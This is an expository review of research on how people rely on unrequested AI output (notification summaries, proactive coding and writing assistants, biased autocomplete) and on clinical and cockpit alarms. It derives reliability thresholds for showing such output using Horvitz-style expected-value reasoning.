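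The main difficulty is collecting enough errors. If 10% of people hold a given false belief after reading the publisher's alert and 20% do after reading a faulty summary, detecting the difference would take about 200 answers in each group. If each participant receives five news summaries a day for two weeks and 5% of them are wrong, each person sees an average of 3.5 errors, so about 60 people would be enough to get 200 answers about faulty summaries. If only one summary in 1,000 is wrong, the study would need nearly 3,000 people. Researchers could plant errors instead, but they could hardly send false news about real people to phones that their owners rely on. They could plant harmless mistakes, such as the wrong attendance at a football match, and correct them afterwards. However, the results might not apply to false reports of an arrest or a resignation, which people would be more likely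 to remember and look up.

Researchers can run large randomized trials of AI summaries on live services. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* describes one in which a video platform compared summaries that recap the facts with summaries that withhold something to create suspense. The trial measured views, which platforms already record. A trial of notifications would also have to ask people what they believed and log when they opened the original. Without that log, a correct answer could mean that the reader doubted the summary, read the article or never looked at the alert.

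## Experiments comparing requested AI output with output that simply appears

The experiments on summaries compared people who had read one text with people who had read another, or none, so they can't show whether a wrong text misleads people more when it simply appears than when they ask for it. A direct test has to keep the advice the same and change only how it reaches the reader. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that came close to such a test.

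### Wrong advice about films

Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what color the team wears in *Bend It Like Beckham* and what pet Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. They could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people seldom describe in writing, because a language model trained mostly on text is likely to make them up. The first experiment used a live model. For the others, the researchers recorded three of its answers to each question and showed participants one of them at random. For the question about Asenath's pet, which is a cat, the recorded answers were a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

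The design depended on advice that was nearly always wrong, because an answer that followed it was then usually an error the person had failed to catch. If the advice had been right nine times in ten, a person who didn't know the answer would have done well to copy it. Fewer people would then have said "I don't know", but that wouldn't have shown whether they had checked the advice.

The participants' trust in the advice may have been reasonable, since they didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so someone used to such models had some reason to trust the advice. The experiments measure how well people notice bad advice, not whether it was reasonable to ask for it.

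In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. The third experiment, called Study 2, also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it, although people with AI got only 10% of the answers right, compared with 28% for those without it. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right.

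### The same advice with and without a request

In Study 3, participants saw the AI's answer only if they chose to consult it. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically beside every question. In both studies, half of the participants won ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| | Study 3, no advice | Study 3, advice on request | Study 4, no advice | Study 4, automatic advice |
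|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 35% | 1% |
| Declined, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% | 11% | 27% | 7% |
| Correct, money at stake | 27% | 16% | 27% | 14% |

Once advice was available, people almost stopped declining, whether or not they had to ask for it. Accuracy was slightly lower with automatic advice. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited participants for each study separately and did not randomize them between studies, so this small difference may reflect who signed up, although the two groups without advice behaved much alike, which makes that explanation less likely. The difference could also be due to chance. Without money at stake, advice lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points in Study 3 and 19.9 in Study 4, a gap of 2.6 points with a margin of error of about five.

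People who could ask the AI for advice did so on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, or 4.53 when money was at stake, so most of them saw almost as much bad advice as the people in Study 4. Their slightly better scores may come entirely from the questions on which they didn't ask. If they did as well on those questions as the group without advice, which got 28% right, they would have got about 8% right on the questions where they did ask, compared with 7% in Study 4. With money at stake, the same calculation gives 12%, compared with 14%. This is a rough estimate, since people probably skipped the advice when they already knew the answer. But it suggests that having to ask helped mainly by reducing how much wrong advice people saw, and that they examined the advice no more closely when they had requested it.

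The questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference in scrutiny. One of the recorded answers about a cartoon turtle was "green", which the researchers counted as acceptable, so a person who copied everything would have scored about 6% on average, barely below the 7% in Study 4. A better test of whether asking helps would use errors that people had a fair chance of noticing.

Money had a clearer effect on accuracy than whether participants asked for the advice. In Study 4, it doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, although participants could not avoid seeing the advice, so some must have overruled it. This effect matters for phone alerts because people who glance at a news summary often have nothing at stake. Even so, ten cents did not make most people careful. Under the payment rule, the average participant would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions with automatic advice and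 about four cents without advice.

The requests in Study 3 were also very limited, because participants had not thought of the question themselves and could not ask a follow-up. The automatic advice in Study 4 appeared while people were already trying to answer the question it addressed, which makes it more like an AI Overview than a notification. People who ask a chatbot their own questions may catch more errors than the participants in Study 3 did. But asking did not by itself make people scrutinize the answer, which challenges the simple view that chat users are more careful than people who receive alerts.

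Asking for AI advice may even signal that a person already intends to accept it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans and could request AI advice. Of the plans they submitted, 53% were more than 80% similar to the AI's when they requested advice, compared with 5% when they declined it. People with less confidence in their own planning, or more in the AI's, followed the advice more closely. Close copying isn't necessarily a mistake, because the AI's plan may have been better.

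### Other tests of advice on demand

An older experiment appears to favor advice on demand. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace, and identified the right one 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, which required them to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

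When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with an average of 48% across the three other designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among those three, but only about 47 people used each design, too few to show that they worked equally well. Waiting or choosing first may account for most of the reduction, so the 48% doesn't show how well advice on demand works by itself.

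People using the three designs also did much worse than people with no AI on the questions where the AI was wrong. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI and 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion at once.

In the meal task, the photograph stayed in view, so someone who paused before clicking the button could look at the plate and form an opinion. For the film questions, people had only their memory, so pausing would have been of little use to someone who had never noticed Asenath's pet. Most news alerts are more like the film questions, because readers have nothing in front of them to check the alert against.

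A longer experiment found that students improved less when they could request help. *Research platform overview* describes a 12-week trial in which more than 200 chess-club students trained on the same app. Everyone received the same automatic tips, but one group could also request help that revealed the solution. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, that group improved by 30% and the others by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge adds that its members knew they were relying on the requested help too much, yet used it more and more.

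The chess trial did not compare equal amounts of help, because one group could request help in addition to getting the automatic tips. It also measured learning, and even correct advice may teach people little. The trial is relevant here because the students were poor judges of when to ask for help. The automatic tips limited how much help they got, which seems to have protected them. Whether unprompted help is riskier than requested help can therefore depend on how much of the work each kind leaves to the user.

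### Coding assistants that speak first

Researchers have mostly studied whether people welcome proactive assistants rather than whether people catch the assistants' mistakes. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five working days as they used an assistant that offered to improve their code's quality. The assistant first showed a small notice, which the programmer had to open to see the suggestion.

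Timing made a large difference. Programmers opened the notice 52% of the time when it appeared just after they had committed changes (recorded a finished piece of work in the project's history). When it appeared after they had rejected an edit from the AI, they opened it only 31% of the time and actively dismissed it 62% of the time. One participant wrote that the offers after rejected edits felt "like advertisement". Only 39 notices followed rejected edits, compared with 155 after commits, but the pattern stayed stable over the five days.

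Kuo and colleagues also found that people spent an average of 45.4 seconds on suggestions the assistant offered unprompted and 101.4 seconds on suggestions they had requested. The researchers interpret the shorter time as a sign that well-timed suggestions fit what the programmer was already thinking about, and so took less effort to understand.

People may instead have checked the offered suggestions less. The study measured the time from when a piece of code appeared until the programmer accepted or copied it, so the averages leave out suggestions that people examined and rejected. The tasks probably differed too, since the assistant offered improvements to code that often already worked, while a programmer may open a chat because something is broken. Nobody measured how many of the accepted suggestions contained errors, so a short reading time could mean either good understanding or little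 scrutiny. The programmers were not especially trusting, since only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

Some suggestions were useful because they addressed problems that users hadn't noticed and so couldn't have asked about. One programmer had followed a software library's own guide and didn't realize that loading a file could cause an error until the assistant pointed it out. Researchers who measure only the errors in unprompted output would miss this benefit.

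Other studies also found that acceptance depends on when an assistant steps in. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a proactive programming agent often disrupted people's work when it intervened at stages where they did not want help. Some participants were also unsure whether they could keep working without interrupting the agent. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers used a customizable assistant for a week. They wanted to be able to ignore a suggestion or develop it in stages, and they judged the timing of suggestions by whether it matched what they were trying to do at that moment.

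Unrequested help can also put people off. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults to imagine preparing a client presentation. In one version, they asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help. In another, ChatGPT or the colleague offered help unasked, with a message such as "Hey, let me help you with this." The unrequested offer made people feel that their competence was in doubt, and those who felt this way were less willing to accept the help. A second experiment with 571 people found a similar effect for AI help, with no significant difference between AI that offered to help and AI that went ahead without permission.

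These results are weak evidence about notification summaries, though they might seem to suggest that people are more guarded toward unrequested AI output. Participants were imagining their reactions, and colleagues would judge them on the task. Unrequested help with such a task might imply that someone is bad at their job, but a phone's summary of a newspaper alert does not. People can also refuse help because it annoys them, which does not make them better at spotting errors in the help they accept.

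### Suggestions that appear while people write

Writing suggestions can change what users think even when they accept none of them, although users seem to be in control because they decide which suggested words enter the text.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

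Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University then led some of the same researchers in two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. As some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words that favored the tests, and they could insert a phrase by pressing the tab key (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). On a five-point scale, these participants' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote without help.

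About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose not to use the suggestions, they may have differed from the others to begin with. But people who disagreed with the AI were probably the most likely to reject its phrases, which would tend to hide a shift toward its position.

In the second experiment, the researchers also measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could track how each person's views changed. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those who saw biased suggestions moved toward the AI's position, while the others' opinions did not change. Warning people about the bias beforehand made no difference. Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced and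 denied that it had influenced them, much as shoppers underestimated the effect of review summaries. The researchers took their final measurement shortly after the task, so the change may not last.

In the first experiment, another group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing, and they were influenced less than the people who received live suggestions. The researchers' paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, attributes part of the difference to people working the AI's views into their own essays. Both the list and the suggestions appeared without a request, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing alongside the AI. It does not show whether asking for each suggestion would have reduced its influence, and the film experiments give little reason to expect that it would.

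*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for the shift among people who accepted no suggestions. A suggestion that appears while a writer is still looking for an idea draws attention to one way of framing the subject, and the writer then thinks within that frame. Someone who rejects a sentence praising standardized tests as fair may still write about fairness, when they might otherwise have written about stress. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but its explanation fits the experimental results.

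Accurate suggestions can also influence what people write. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write about a short story, with or without an AI text in a panel beside the editor. The researchers had checked the AI texts for accuracy. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote responses closer to it in wording and tone. Only the analytical task came with a complete answer, while the creative task came with an outline, so it is unclear whether the stronger imitation came from the form of help or the task.

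## What studies of alarms show about reliability and attention

Alarms, such as a cockpit collision warning or the beep of a heart monitor, are the longest-studied kind of machine output that users don't ask for. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) traces research on how well people and alarms detect events together back to 1964. Alarm researchers have studied what happens to people's attention after dozens or hundreds of outputs, when they have learned how often the machine is wrong, whereas experiments on AI text usually show each person a handful of outputs.

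An alarm prompts people to act, and in doing so they usually find out whether it was right. A pilot looks for the other aircraft, for example, or a nurse goes to the bed. An AI notification summary seldom calls for action, and it often takes the place of the text that would correct it. Suggestions from agents such as Muse and Dots are closer to alarms, because the software looks for an event, such as a fall in price, and then interrupts the user.

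### Why an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms

Signal detection theory, the standard way to score alarms, sorts every case into one of four outcomes. When the event occurs, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When it does not occur, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs.

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real events. It catches 90% of the events and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases.

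| | Real event (100 cases) | No event (9,900 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 495 false alarms |
| Silence | 10 misses | 9,405 correct rejections |

The detector gives 585 alarms, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are right. Yet it is correct in 9,495 of the 10,000 cases, or 95%, because in most cases there is no real event and it gives no alarm. If real events were ten times as common, the same detector would give 900 hits and 450 false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms would be right.

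Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, but the detector then misses more events. Designers usually accept the false alarms because they assume a miss is worse. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alarms from some air traffic control systems may be false.

The base rate matters a great deal for proactive agents. An agent that checks all of a person's purchases every day for refunds they could claim will examine thousands of cases and find few valid ones. Even if it rarely misjudges a case, most of its suggestions could be wrong. The base rate matters less for notification summaries, because the phone summarizes whatever arrives.

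### The 70% finding

An imperfect aid must be about 70% reliable before people do better with it than without it, according to the best-known estimate, which comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. In *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain how Wickens and Dixon reached this figure and repeat the analysis with a different method.

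Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no clear difference. They gave a few scores of 2 or −2 to studies that tested several levels of reliability. They fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all cases it got right, including those where it stayed silent. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a margin of error from 63% to 77%.

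Rein and colleagues dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison, added three others and measured how large each effect was, not just whether it was significant. Their line, based on 34 comparisons from 12 studies, crossed zero, the point between harm and benefit, at 65% reliability, but the margin of error ran from 39% to 72%. All the harmful effects came from two studies by Wickens and Dixon's own research group, both of which had people do several tasks at once, and without those studies the line would not cross zero.

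The table gives some of the results that Rein and colleagues combined. The last column shows the aid's effect in standard deviations, and a negative number means people did worse with the aid.

| Task | Cases the aid got right | Alerts that were right | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | 75% | 23% | +1.02 and +1.84 |
| Baggage screening | 78% | 47% | +0.61 to +2.46 |
| Air traffic control | 75% | 75% | +0.49 |
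| Operating a drone | 80% | 89% | −0.33 and −0.02 |
| Simulated flight | 60% | 56% | −2.37 and −2.23 |

People searching a display did much better with an aid even though most of its alerts were false. Drone operators gained nothing from an aid whose alerts were usually right. Across all the studies, Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between the share of alerts that were right and the benefit to the user, so the 15% in the worked example doesn't make that detector useless. The benefit depends largely on the task and on how easily the user can check an alert.

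The 70% figure can't serve as a standard for news summaries, mainly because both analyses included only studies in which users could see all the raw data. Baggage screeners, for example, could see the X-ray image whether or not the aid flagged it. The figure therefore applies to people who can combine their own judgment of the data with the aid's, which someone who sees only a summary can't do.

An alarm's measured reliability also depends on how many correctly ignored cases researchers count. Rein and colleagues evaluated a program that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. It passed the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored as a success, and fell short if they counted none. A phone maker could similarly raise its phone's score by counting every message the phone correctly ignored.

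An aid stops being better than no aid when its reliability falls to 70%. Without an aid, the reader of a news alert sees the publisher's own sentence, which is already short and rarely wrong. The AI Overviews that Oumi tested and the summaries that Pandey and colleagues tested would both pass a 70% test, but a summary tool that garbled three alerts in ten would leave readers worse informed than the original alerts would. A sensible threshold also has to account for how much harm a mistake does, which the 70% figure does not.

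### When alarms are often false

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how people respond to different kinds of faulty alarm. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the students had to press a key. The simulated-flight results in the table come from the published version of this experiment.

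One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond when it was right. Those with a perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds and those with no alarm took 0.91, so frequent false alarms made people slower than having no alarm. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. The students with frequent false alarms still responded to 93% of the real failures, so they weren't ignoring the alarm. They probably checked the gauge first, but not always well, since they also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

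False alarms also changed what the students did when the alarm was silent. This alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. But their control of the joystick suffered even during silent periods, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people conclude the whole machine is unreliable.

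Wickens and Colcombe found a more favorable result for false alarms. Student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while a display warned them of other traffic. The warning system made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in another. With more false alarms, the pilots were less ready to act on a warning, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to these results. The findings may be more favorable than those of the joystick experiment because 72% of the warnings were still right in the experiment with more false alarms, compared with 56% in the joystick experiment.

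Phone owners might likewise learn to doubt summaries that are often wrong, but only if they notice the errors. In the joystick experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right, but a phone doesn't show whether a summary is right. If 5% of summaries are wrong and the owner notices a quarter of the errors, the summaries will seem wrong only about 1% of the time.

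### When alarms are usually right

A reliable alarm lets people attend to something else, which is its purpose. In the joystick experiment, students with the perfect alarm controlled the target better than those whose alarm missed failures. The second group had to watch the gauge themselves, and they caught 95% of the failures their alarm missed. The danger is that people stop watching a machine that seldom needs watching. The perfect alarm never missed a failure, so this experiment can't show how many its users would have overlooked if it had.

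Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported in 1993 that people doing several tasks in a flight simulator were much worse at catching an automated monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People caught the failures easily when watching the monitor was their only task, but most people who glance at a phone alert are also doing something else.

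Automating a task completely doesn't remove the human work either. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites a 1996 experiment showing that the task becomes an extra duty to monitor the machine, which people do poorly over long periods. A phone owner who reads only summaries has this duty in principle, though few would think of it that way.

People can also trust reliable machines too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from research on diagnostic aids that people depend on an aid more as it improves, but by less than the improvement warrants. They overrule a very good aid too often and do worse than if they had followed it. This may be because people in that research usually have their own evidence to weigh against the aid's advice.

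Reduced checking can cancel out a small improvement in an AI summarizer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are wrong and readers catch half of the errors, so 25 get through. If the maker cuts the errors to 40 but readers check less and catch only 30%, 28 get through. If the maker cuts the errors to 10, at most 10 get through, even if nobody checks. A large improvement is therefore worth having, but readers may believe nearly all the remaining errors.

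### Warnings in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best evidence from everyday work, because their computers record both the alert and the response. One of the most thoroughly measured systems, the Epic Sepsis Model, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. According to its maker, 731 American hospitals were using the second version in August 2025.

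Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. About 3.3% of the patients developed sepsis. The researchers set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The updated model was better on every measure, but because sepsis is rare, most of the patients it flagged still didn't have it.

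Counting patients makes the alerts look more accurate than they seem to staff, because one patient can set off many alerts. For every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston, where 14.5% of flagged hospital stays involved sepsis, almost the same as in the worked example. But when the researchers assessed the predictions hour by hour, only about 4% of alerts were right, or one true alert for every 24 false ones.

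Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to interrupt staff less. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting left the model barely better than chance at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. They think that an early false alert often silenced a later one that would have come just in time. Any app that limits how often it interrupts users could create the same problem.

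Even so, a warning that is right one time in seven can be worthwhile if a nurse can check the patient in a few minutes and quick treatment may save a life. Checking the patient also shows whether the warning was right, while a reader cannot confirm an AI summary just by looking at it again.

Clinicians override most alerts about drugs that may be dangerous together. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined studies of these alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found an override rate of 79.8%. The rate was 90% in an earlier analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024).

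Prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode drug allergy alerts even more often. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers there received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts, and 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

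Many of the overrides were probably correct. In 70% of cases the patient had already taken the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had taken it after the allergy went on record. Only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. However, doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipated an alert and picked a meaningless reason for overriding it. Doctors who do this may dismiss an alert that matters, even if they are right nearly every time.

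An override rate doesn't show whether people dismissed alerts out of good judgment or habit. In the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five studies looked at patient outcomes. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure "alert fatigue", the tendency to dismiss alerts because too many are irrelevant.

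The causes are also uncertain. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish between overload, when people have too much to process, and desensitization, when they have seen the same alert too often. Timing matters too. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and dismissing an alert about something else, much as programmers dismissed suggestions that came at the wrong moment. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, reports that some staff switch the alarms off. In that review, 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects.

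Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Researchers could apply this measure to notification summaries by recording how often people open the original after faulty and accurate summaries, both in their first weeks with the feature and six months later. A fall for faulty summaries would suggest that people had become less watchful, while a fall only for accurate ones would suggest that they had learned which summaries to trust.

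## How reliable unprompted output should be

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued that software should act without a user's request only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. A similar calculation gives the reliability threshold for AI text, which is the lowest probability of being correct at which showing the text does more good than harm.

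### Horvitz's rule for acting unasked

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

The person either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each one a value between 0 and 1. For example, getting wanted help might be worth 1 and going without it 0.4, while an unwanted calendar window might be worth 0.3 and not being interrupted 0.9. Acting then gains 0.6 if the person wants help and loses 0.6 if not, so LookOut should act whenever the probability that the person wants help is above 50%. In general, the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the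 loss and the gain.

The threshold changes with the situation. If the person is absorbed in other work, an unwanted window might be worth 0 instead of 0.3, which raises the threshold to 60%. If the person is in a hurry, going without help might be worth 0 instead of 0.4, which lowers the threshold to about 38%. These numbers are invented, but Horvitz describes both effects.

LookOut could also ask the person what they wanted, so it had two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one. Horvitz also recommended that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, for example, it opened the calendar at the right week. A phone could similarly show the first words of the original message when it is unsure of its summary.

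Recent research on proactive assistants uses the same structure. *PASK* (2026) subtracts a weighted penalty for interruption from the value of the help, and the assistant should stay silent when the help doesn't justify the interruption. People value their attention differently, so *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) calculates a break-even value of attention, above which users are better off with an agent that asks fewer questions. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) notes that the burden of interruption also varies during the day. It is generally greater the busier a person is, and may be smaller while they are waiting for an agent to finish a task.

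Horvitz's probability was the chance that the user wanted help, and it did not account for whether the help was correct. LookOut's users had just opened the email, so they could easily spot a wrong date and correct it before saving the appointment. Another risk with a notification summary is that the reader believes a false statement in it.

### A threshold for text that may be wrong

The calculation for AI text needs five quantities:

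- p is the probability that the output is correct.
- B is the benefit to the reader if it is correct, compared with seeing nothing from the AI.
- H is the harm if it is wrong and the reader doesn't notice.
- c is the catch rate, the share of errors that readers notice in time.
- A is the cost of the reader's attention.

The reader gains B with probability p. With probability 1 − p the output is wrong, and the reader misses the error with probability 1 − c and suffers H. An error that the reader catches costs only attention. The expected value of showing the output is therefore:

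pB − (1 − p)(1 − c)H − A

If silence is worth zero, the output is worth showing when this sum is above zero. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > [(1 − c)H + A] / [B + (1 − c)H]

The highest tolerable error rate is 100% minus the minimum reliability, or (B − A) / [B + (1 − c)H]. If the attention needed to read the text (A) is at least as great as the text's value (B), this rate is zero or negative, and even a perfect system should not produce unprompted output.

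If readers catch every error, c is 1 and the threshold is A divided by B. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal, Fourney and Horvitz, 2023) used a rule of this form for Copilot, a program that suggests code whenever a programmer pauses. The rule counted only time, comparing the time spent waiting for a suggestion and checking it with the writing time saved if it was accepted. If checking takes 5 seconds and a good suggestion saves 20, a suggestion is worth showing when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The 535 programmers in the data accepted only about one suggestion in five. Such a low threshold is reasonable only if programmers find or repair the bad suggestions, because the rule has no term for a fault that nobody notices.

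The table applies the full formula to four cases, all with H = 10, so an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a correct and useful answer does good.

| Case | B | c | A | Threshold | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Requested answer, if leaving the question unanswered costs 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Unprompted output, equally useful | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
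| Unprompted output, less useful | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 99% | 1% |

In the first case, 40% of errors get past the reader, so the expected harm of a wrong answer is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the threshold is 4 / (1 + 4), or 80%. The second case adds a penalty, R, for silence, because somebody who asks a question and gets no answer has wasted the time it took to type it and must look elsewhere. Silence is then worth −0.5 instead of zero, so R = 0.5 is subtracted from the numerator, and the threshold falls to 3.5 / 5, or 70%.

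The last case is closest to a notification summary, which may save its reader only a few seconds over reading the original message. Because the benefit is so small, the system should be wrong no more than about once in a hundred times.

These values are invented to show the structure, and nobody has measured them for a real product. Only the ratios between B, H, A and R matter, so doubling all four would not change the standards. AI Overviews were right 91% of the time on Oumi's questions, but this doesn't show that they meet the standard in the third row, because that standard depends on the invented values. With H = 20 instead of 10, it would be about 96%.

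A proactive agent must estimate both Horvitz's probability and this one, because a suggestion can be correct and still unwanted. If only 60% of the suggestions in the third row concern something the user cares about, the average benefit falls from 1 to 0.6 and the threshold rises from 91% to 95%.

### The case for a separate standard

In the table, unprompted output needs to be more reliable than requested output partly because its readers are assumed to catch only 5% of errors, compared with 60% for requested output. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who had asked for the AI's advice seemed to examine it no more closely than people who saw it automatically. If readers of requested output also catch only 5% of errors, its threshold rises from 80% to just over 90%, almost the same as the 91% for equally useful unprompted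 output.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on users checking the output. If all users catch 5% of errors, a requested answer must be at least 86% reliable when the loss from leaving the question unanswered is 0.5, while the less useful unprompted output must be at least 99% reliable. Most of this gap comes from the lower benefit, and the attention that unprompted output takes up and the small loss from staying silent add to it. A stricter standard for notification summaries can therefore be justified even if chatbot users check no more carefully than anyone else.

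A high standard of reliability can't be justified for every kind of unprompted output, because the benefit isn't always small. A summary of 40 messages in a family's group chat may save several minutes. The benefit of Google's AI Overviews is moderate, since the reader has a question but would still get a page of links without an overview. Unprompted warnings can also be useful, because people can't ask about a danger they don't know exists.

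An urgent warning can reverse the ranking. Suppose an agent notices that a medicine the user bought may be on a recall list. A correct warning is worth 10, and a false one leads to a needless call to the pharmacy, so H is 1. If the user catches half of the false warnings before calling, and the loss from interrupting the user is 0.1, the threshold is only about 6%. Hospitals accept similar odds when they use sepsis alerts that are mostly false. The low threshold applies only to the warning. If the agent instead told the user that the medicine was safe, an error could do great harm, so the threshold would be very high.

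Requested answers can also need to be very reliable. If a parent asks a chatbot how much of a drug to give a toddler, H might be 100. Even if the parent catches 60% of errors, the reliability threshold is about 98%, well above the 91% for the equally useful unprompted output in the table.

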